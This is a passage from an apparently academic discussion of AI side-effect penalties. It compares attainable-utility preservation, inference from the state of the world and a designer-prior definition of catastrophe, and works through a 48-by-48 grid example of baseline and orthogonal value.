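The proposal of Amodei and colleagues assumed that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Inference from the state derives this from evidence and gives a reason in each case, but only for features that people have had a chance to affect. However, it protects the vase differently from the delayed specification game. Shah and colleagues' main algorithm settles on a single reward function, under which broken vases are bad, so the robot has no uncertainty for a later correction to resolve. They also describe a version that samples many reward functions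 that fit the evidence, although they found it noisy and slow. Those samples could serve as the reward prior in Theorem 2.9. The robot would then protect the vase partly because Alice probably likes it and partly because she might have a use for it that the evidence does not reveal.

### Whose prior it is

So far, the prior has been the agent's own. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that this is the wrong prior for judging whether an agent is safe. The designers install the agent's prior, so it is a component of the algorithm, like a learning rate. Evaluating the agent by that prior would mean judging the algorithm by one of the parts being tested. Marklund et al. therefore use a prior that expresses the uncertainty of the designer or some third party.

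Marklund and colleagues explain designers' uncertainty about their own preferences as *specification uncertainty*. Given enough time, a designer could in principle write down a reward function that captured everything they want, but before they start, they don't know what the finished program would look like. A probability distribution can represent that ignorance. This fits the delayed specification game quite well, because the correction arrives when the designer has finished working out what to write, and the correction rate depends on how long that takes.

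The designer's prior also has to connect the reward with the present state of the world. Marklund and colleagues define the *baseline value* as the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* as the value to expect from a very simple course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences, such as a random state at every step. They count a fall from the baseline value to the orthogonal value as a catastrophe.

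In their example, the world is a point on a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One random square is the best and another is the worst. Averaged over the prior, every square has a reward of zero, so the orthogonal value is zero. But people have already moved the world close to the best square and will continue to move it closer, which gives a baseline value of about 7.8, out of a maximum of about 10. Just over half of the baseline value comes from the present state and the rest from expected improvements. Such a prior can also account for oxygen, because it only requires that people's preferences match the state of the world, for whatever reason.

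AUP's random rewards have no such connection and have the same mean in every state, so the baseline value equals the orthogonal value. If the world were scrambled, a designer who held this prior would expect to lose only the options that the scrambling closed off.

If the prior belongs to the agent, its implausibility isn't necessarily an objection to AUP. The designers may give the agent a prior that nobody believes because it makes the agent behave well, just as people use ridge regression because it predicts well. But then the match between the penalty and an expected loss shows only that the agent does well by the prior it was given, which isn't evidence that it is safe. If the prior belongs to the designers, the match would justify the penalty only for designers who hold that prior, and no designer thinks a burnt kitchen is as likely to please people as an intact one.

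The density bound connects the two readings. The agent computes its penalty with $q$, the designer's beliefs are $p$, and $c$ measures how badly $q$ can underestimate the probability of what the designer considers likely. Designers who could write down $p$ would use it. They use a random or uniform $q$ because writing down $p$ takes the time and effort that specification uncertainty describes. Inference from the state of the world can bring $q$ closer to $p$ without that work.
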